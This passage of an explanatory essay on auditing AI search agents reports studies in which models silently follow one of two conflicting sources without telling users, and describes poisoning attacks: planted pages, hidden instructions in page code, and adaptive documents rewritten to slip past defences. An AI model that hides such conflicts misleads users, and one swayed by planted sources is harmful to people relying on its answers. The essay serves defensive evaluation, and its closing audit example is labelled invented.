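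More recent studies confirm that models often pick a side without mentioning it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had passed a check for correctness. Of these, 32 (12.5%) ignored a conflict between sources. The true share is probably higher, because the evaluation stopped at the first fault it found in each answer, and 112 answers failed before the test for conflicts, mostly because their sources shared an origin. Of the 144 answers that were tested for conflicts, 22% ignored one.

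Training can reduce the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to score answers on their use of sources, then used the scores to train a second model that wrote answers. The share of answers that had independent support and overlooked no conflict rose from 19.1% to 40.2%, as judged by a separate model.

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, examined what happens inside a model when it doesn't mention a conflict between its sources. They gave a very small Qwen model (0.8 billion parameters) two contradictory documents and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It mentioned the conflict in 35.3% of 1,500 answers. About 12% of the answers broke off early, which lowers that figure somewhat.

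A pattern in the model's internal activity predicted almost perfectly which document an answer would follow. A different, weaker pattern was linked to whether the model would mention the conflict. Assefa and Cho then took 109 cases where the model had not mentioned the conflict, strengthened the activity linked to disclosure, and pushed the model away from choosing a side. The model then mentioned the conflict in 46 of them. Choosing a source and telling the user about the choice therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this model. A monitor could in principle flag answers in which a model has chosen a side without disclosing the conflict, but nobody has shown that this works in the large models behind commercial agents. Those models also leave out conflicts, as GPT-5.2 did in the test by Östling and Kurfalı.

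A designer can use a program, rather than the model, to report disagreement between sources. If the agent has already answered from each source separately, the program can compare the answers and add any disagreement to the response, with the number of sources on each side. This shows readers a lone claim without implying that the sources are evenly split.

Disclosing an unconfirmed lone report can also help an attacker. The maker of C may only want buyers to hesitate, and one planted page about ozone could put a warning in every answer about purifier A. A designer could limit this by having the agent mention such reports only when they concern a serious danger, such as a fire rather than a rattle. But the maker of C would then have a reason to plant a page about fires instead.

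## Stating a guarantee and testing it

To be testable, a claim that an agent is "hard to manipulate" must specify which part of the conclusion should stay stable, how much that part may change, which queries the claim covers and what the attacker may write. The auditor also needs a way to separate the effect of a planted source from ordinary variation in the agent's conclusions.

### Choosing what to measure

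An agent's conclusion is text, so an auditor first has to reduce it to something comparable. There are several options:

| Output | Example | Change between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Purifier A gets 4.2 out of 5 | Difference in points |
| Stance | Purifier A is worth its price | 1 if the stance differs, 0 if it doesn't |
| Top recommendation | Purifier A | 1 if the name differs, 0 if it doesn't |
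| Set of claims | A is quiet and has cheap filters | Share of all claims that only one answer makes |

The result can depend on how we measure a change in the agent's conclusion. If a planted page adds the false claim that purifier A gives off ozone, the agent may still recommend A. The top recommendation is then unchanged, but one of the agent's three claims is new, so the set of claims has changed by 33%.

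A program can read a score or a product name directly if the agent must put it in a fixed field. Prose is harder to score. The simplest method is to search the answer for the attacker's words, but an answer may mention a false claim in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong planted one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and scored the same saved answers both by text search and with a language model as judge. Text search found the attacker's answer in 60 responses without TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages, and in 60 with it. The judge found that 35 responses endorsed the attacker's answer without TrustRAG and only 11 with it.

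The scoring method also changed which defence looked better. On Natural Questions, text search found the attacker's answer in 42 responses with an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword method and in 46 with TrustRAG. The judge found that 20 responses endorsed the attacker's answer with the keyword method, compared with 7 with TrustRAG.

People checked 95 of the judge's decisions about endorsement. The judge answered yes or no in 69 cases, and people agreed with 64 of those answers. It left the other 26 cases undecided. An auditor should report undecided cases separately instead of counting them as safe.

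### Influence and ordinary variation

Let g(S) be the measured output when the agent reads the sources S, and let d be the change between two outputs. An auditor can then measure the influence of one source in three ways:

- leave-one-out: d(g(S), g(S \ {s})), which removes a source s
- add-one: d(g(S), g(S ∪ {z})), which adds a planted source z
- replace-one: d(g(S), g((S \ {s}) ∪ {z})), which swaps s for z.

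Leave-one-out, the test Naphade ran on Llama, helps explain an answer an agent has already given. But it can miss a planted claim that appears in two sources, because removing either source leaves the claim in the other. The other two measures test what an attacker could do.

An agent can give different answers to the same question even if its sources stay the same. Suppose it recommends purifier A in 80% of runs and purifier B in 20%. Two such runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If a planted page lowers A's share to 60%, a run with the page and a run without it disagree 44% of the time. The page adds only 12 points, so a test that attributed all the disagreement to the page would overstate its effect almost fourfold.

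Subtracting the two rates can also hide a large effect. If the agent normally picks A and B equally often, two ordinary runs disagree half the time. If a planted page makes the agent always pick B, a run with the page and an ordinary run also disagree half the time. The difference is then zero, even though B's share has risen from 50% to 100%.

It is safer to run each version many times and compare how often each recommendation appears. This gives a change of 20 points in the first example and 50 in the second. The auditor should also compare two batches of runs without the planted page, to see how large a gap chance alone produces. If each batch has 100 runs and the agent has an 80% chance of recommending A in each run, the gap will be about 11 points or less in 95% of such comparisons.

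SearchGEO shows why this baseline matters. Chen and colleagues had a judge rate, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's goal, then subtracted the rating of one run without an attack. Instructions hidden in a page's code almost never won a recommendation, and on average they moved the other 570 answers slightly away from the attacker's goal. Yet 14 of those answers (2.5%) moved at least 0.3 towards it. The attack may have caused some of these shifts, but ordinary variation probably explains many of them.

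The 9.6% figure for the forged-credentials page is well above that level, but the 3.0% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not. Although the model never recommended an invented brand, 8 of its 264 answers under attack moved by at least 0.3. Without repeated clean runs, nobody can tell whether the planted pages caused those eight shifts.

The auditor also has to decide whether to reuse saved sources or search again for each run. Reusing saved sources isolates how the agent reads them. Searching again tests the whole product but adds variation, as the repeated questions to Reddit Answers showed.

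### Cheaper estimates of influence

Measuring leave-one-out influence for 50 sources takes 51 sets of runs. Context attribution methods use less computation to estimate how much each part of a prompt contributed to an answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. An ordinary citation shows at most that a source supports the answer. If a model misreads a page, attribution can identify that page even though the page doesn't support what the model wrote.

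Most of these methods don't generate new answers. They take the original answer R and calculate how probable the model finds it after a source has gone. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the influence of source s as

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C \ {s})

where Q is the question and C is the set of sources. If removing a page cuts the probability of R from 50% to 5%, its score is log 10, or about 2.3. The calculation has no random variation between runs, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

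AttriBoT speeds up this calculation by reusing earlier calculations, testing whole paragraphs before single sentences, and substituting a smaller model from the same family. Together, these shortcuts can make it more than 300 times faster, but they lose some accuracy. When small models discarded half of the sources, they kept about 90% of the important ones.

ContextCite removes random groups of sources and fits a simple formula to the results, with one weight per source. Most weights are zero because a few sources usually account for an answer. In one example, 32 tests were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted prompt injections, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But the formula adds the sources' effects, so it can be wrong when they interact, as two copies of the same claim do.

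These shortcuts come with no proof of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, provide one. Their method estimates every leave-one-out effect to within an error proportional to ε, with a number of model evaluations proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The formula doesn't include the length of the prompt, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations for a prompt of any length.

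The proof assumes stability. To define it, the researchers let each piece of text fade out gradually and write the model's output as a series whose later terms describe more complicated effects. Stability requires those terms to shrink quickly. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with this, but larger models may behave differently.

A relevant source can still get a low score. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that removing a source may change nothing if the model already knows the fact. They compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, ranked sources before and after a model trained on some of the same material. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two rankings agreed at only 0.36–0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that deletes low-scoring sources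 could therefore remove the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

Attribution helps choose which sources to examine when an answer looks wrong. It can't set a limit on how far a planted source could move the answer, because it measures only the effect of text already in the prompt, and an attacker can write different text.

### A template for the guarantee

The template below is not a published standard. It takes the idea of a worst-case limit from τ-robustness, as Xiang and colleagues define it, and adds a tolerance, a share of queries and a minimum number of independent origins:

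> Adding or replacing one source changes the chosen output by more than δ on at most a fraction α of queries of class Q with at least m independent origins. This holds against [a named set of attacks / any content].

In symbols, let I(q, z) be the influence of planted source z on query q, and let Z be the set of texts the attacker may use. The guarantee is then

Pr[ max I(q, z) > δ ] ≤ α

where the maximum is over every z in Z and the probability is over queries drawn from Q.

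The minimum m excludes cases like the hot-dog test, where the planted page was the only source. It must count origins instead of pages, so that five copies of a press release count once. The planted source must also count as a single origin, or one author could exceed the limit by posting several pages.

The tolerance δ depends on the output. It might be 0.3 stars for a rating, or a 10-point change in how often the agent recommends purifier A. The share α allows for close cases, since one more source can decide any evenly divided vote.

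A developer should also specify the version of the agent and whether the guarantee assumes that the planted source reaches the model. A guarantee that makes this assumption is stricter. Without it, part of the protection may come from the search engine and can disappear when the engine changes its ranking.

The maximum in the formula makes the guarantee stricter than a limit on the average attack success rate. For Gemini 3 Flash, the four one-page attacks in SearchGEO succeeded on 1, 8, 1 and 12 of the 44 queries, an average of 12.5%. An attacker who could pick the best attack for each query would succeed on between 12 and 22 queries, depending on how much the four sets of queries overlap. For those four attacks, the smallest α that fits the results is therefore between 27% and 50%.

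### Fixed tests, adaptive attacks and certificates

A test with a fixed set of planted texts can support a guarantee limited to those texts, but not one that covers all possible content. Xiang and colleagues warn that measuring a system's robustness by attacking it overestimates that robustness if a better attack exists.

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack to get past it. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence and tests it against such an attacker. The defence screens documents when they enter the collection, ranks the retrieved ones by trust, and compares answers from three language models. With five planted documents per question, a published attack succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 1% with it.

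The researchers then adapted the planted documents to the screening step, and all 500 passed. The attack now succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On a second set of questions, it succeeded 85% of the time with the defence and 86% without it. The later steps gave little protection because they all relied on the same retrieved documents. The three language models often agreed, but only because they had read the same planted text.

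*TriShieldRAG* also shows that calculations need to be checked against measurements. Mohanty and colleagues calculated that the later steps would work as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were planted. In their main test, the limit was about 21%. Even with one planted document in five (20%), just below that limit, the attack succeeded on 13% of questions.

Other defences have failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These percentages don't carry over to false evidence, but they show that a defence with a low attack success rate on a fixed test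 can still fail against attacks adapted to it.

Adapting to a defence can also weaken an attack. In the *TriShieldRAG* experiment, the revised documents worked less well than the originals when there was no defence (56% against 79%). *ReliabilityRAG* reports a similar trade-off. Its adapted attack was more likely to pass the filter but did less harm to a system without one. An auditor should therefore run the adapted attack with and without the defence.

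A failed adaptive attack does not prove a guarantee, since an attacker with more time might succeed. The auditor should state how many attempts the attackers had and what they could see. A single successful attack, however, disproves a guarantee that covers any content.

Only a certificate can establish a guarantee that covers any inserted content. Certificates and attack tests can give very different results, as RobustRAG shows. For the 100 questions about current events, its certificates support an α of 33% against one inserted passage with any content, because 33 of its correct answers had no certificate. Xiang and colleagues report that the two attacks they tried succeeded about 10% of the time, so a guarantee that named only those attacks could set a lower α. Nobody knows how much of the gap between these figures a better attacker could exploit.

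### What zero successes can show

If an attack succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the probability of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An auditor who sees no successes can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Zero successes in 308 independent trials gives an upper limit of about 1%, which applies only to the attacks and type of query tested.

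The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is weaker than that. Only 264 of its 308 SearchGEO cases contained an attack, and only 176 of those used a single planted page. If the cases were independent, the upper limit would be 1.1% for all attacks and 1.7% for single-page attacks.

The cases are not independent, because all six attacks used the same 44 queries. A model that knows a lot about diabetes supplements will probably resist all six attacks on the query about them. In the template, n is the number of queries, so n is 44 and the upper limit on α is about 7%. Supporting an α of 1% would take about 300 different queries with no successful attacks.

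The same problem affects tests that do find successes. In Dahal and Xiong's experiments, each group of ten questions shared planted passages. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole groups, so that related questions were not treated as separate evidence.

The rule of three doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who picks the text most likely to work. If 300 randomly chosen reviews all fail, that sets no upper limit on the success rate of a review that someone has spent a week improving.

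### Three figures to report together

An agent that ignores everything it reads can't be influenced by a planted source. It is also useless. An influence figure therefore needs two others beside it:

- influence of a planted item, after allowing for ordinary variation
- accuracy on clean sources
- survival of true minority evidence, meaning how often a correct report from a single source still appears in the answer.

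Dahal and Xiong show how to measure the first two together. They saved four answers to each question: with and without a planted passage, and with and without the defence. This reveals harm that an attack success rate does not show. For example, with one planted passage, a defence that only told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsement of the attacker's answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

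Combining the four results into one number can mislead. A text search found the attacker's answer in 17% of HotpotQA responses without a planted passage and 60% with one, a gap of 43 points. TrustRAG reduced the gap to 31 points, but the rate under attack was still 60%. The gap shrank only because the rate without an attack rose to 29%.

Accuracy on clean sources can be hard to establish. When Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG on 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge couldn't classify 147 of the answers as correct or incorrect, compared with 80 without a defence. TrustRAG greatly reduced how often the system endorsed false answers, but the test can't show whether it also reduced correct answers.

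An auditor needs a separate test of whether the agent discards evidence that only a few sources support, because ordinary accuracy questions usually have answers that most sources support. The auditor can collect cases in which one early report later proved correct, and give the agent only the sources that existed at the time.

### Auditing a review summarizer

This audit is an invented example, and so are all its results. A shop's agent reads every review of a product, writes a summary and gives the product a rating out of 5. The shop wants to make the following promise:

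> Among products with reviews from at least 20 separate buyers, adding one review of any of six named types changes the rating by more than 0.3 stars for at most 5%.

The shop uses proof of purchase to count buyers. The six types of review include a short complaint, a detailed report of a safety defect and praise for a competing product.

1. The auditors draw 200 qualifying products at random, save their reviews and fix the version of the agent.
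2. For each product, they generate ten summaries and average the ratings.
3. They add one planted review, generate ten more summaries and compare the two averages. They repeat this for the other five types and keep the largest of the six changes.
4. They generate six more batches of ten with nothing added, and again keep the largest change from the first average.

Step 4 needs six batches because the largest of six chance differences is usually bigger than a single one. Comparing six attacks with one clean batch would therefore overstate the planted reviews' influence. The whole test takes 130 summaries per product, or 26,000 in total.

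The ratings of 26 products (13%) change by more than 0.3 stars with a planted review, compared with four products (2%) without one. The difference is 11 percentage points, so the agent fails the test. The auditors could have been 95% confident that the true share was below 5% only if no more than four products had exceeded the limit.

A second team then tries an adaptive attack on 40 of the products, rewriting the planted review up to 50 times for each. The best of 50 attempts may look successful by luck, so the auditors retest it with new summaries. The ratings of 14 products (35%) still change by more than 0.3 stars.

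The shop has a program average the buyers' star ratings. If a product has at least 20 ratings, adding one can move the average by at most 4/21, or 0.19 stars, and replacing one can move it by at most 4/20, or 0.20 stars. The promise therefore holds for every such product, whatever the planted review contains. This is a certificate, so the rating needs no further attack tests. The certificate still assumes that nobody can post as several buyers.

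The written part of the summary needs a separate test, since a planted review can add a false warning without changing the rating much. The shop tries two designs. Version 2 mentions a complaint only if at least two buyers make it. Version 3 follows the same rule but also lists every reported safety defect, with the number of buyers who reported it. To measure how often true reports reach the summary, the auditors find 50 products with a defect that a recall later confirmed, and use the reviews as they stood when only one buyer had reported it.

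| Invented results | Version 1: model does everything | Version 2: two buyers needed | Version 3: lone safety reports listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating changes by more than 0.3 stars, with a planted review | 26 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Same, with nothing added | 4 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Summary includes a planted safety report | 150 of 200 | 8 of 200 | 184 of 200 |
| Summary names the most common complaint correctly, clean reviews | 186 of 200 | 184 of 200 | 184 of 200 |
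| Summary includes a true lone safety report | 39 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Version 2 leaves out 48 of the 50 true warnings, but it still looks best if the shop reports only the effect of planted reviews and accuracy on clean ones. Version 3 includes 92% of the true warnings and 92% of the planted ones, because the agent can't tell from a lone review which kind it is.

If the shop chooses Version 3, it can promise that one review will never move the rating by more than 0.2 stars. A safety report from one buyer could still be false, so the summary should show that only one buyer made it.
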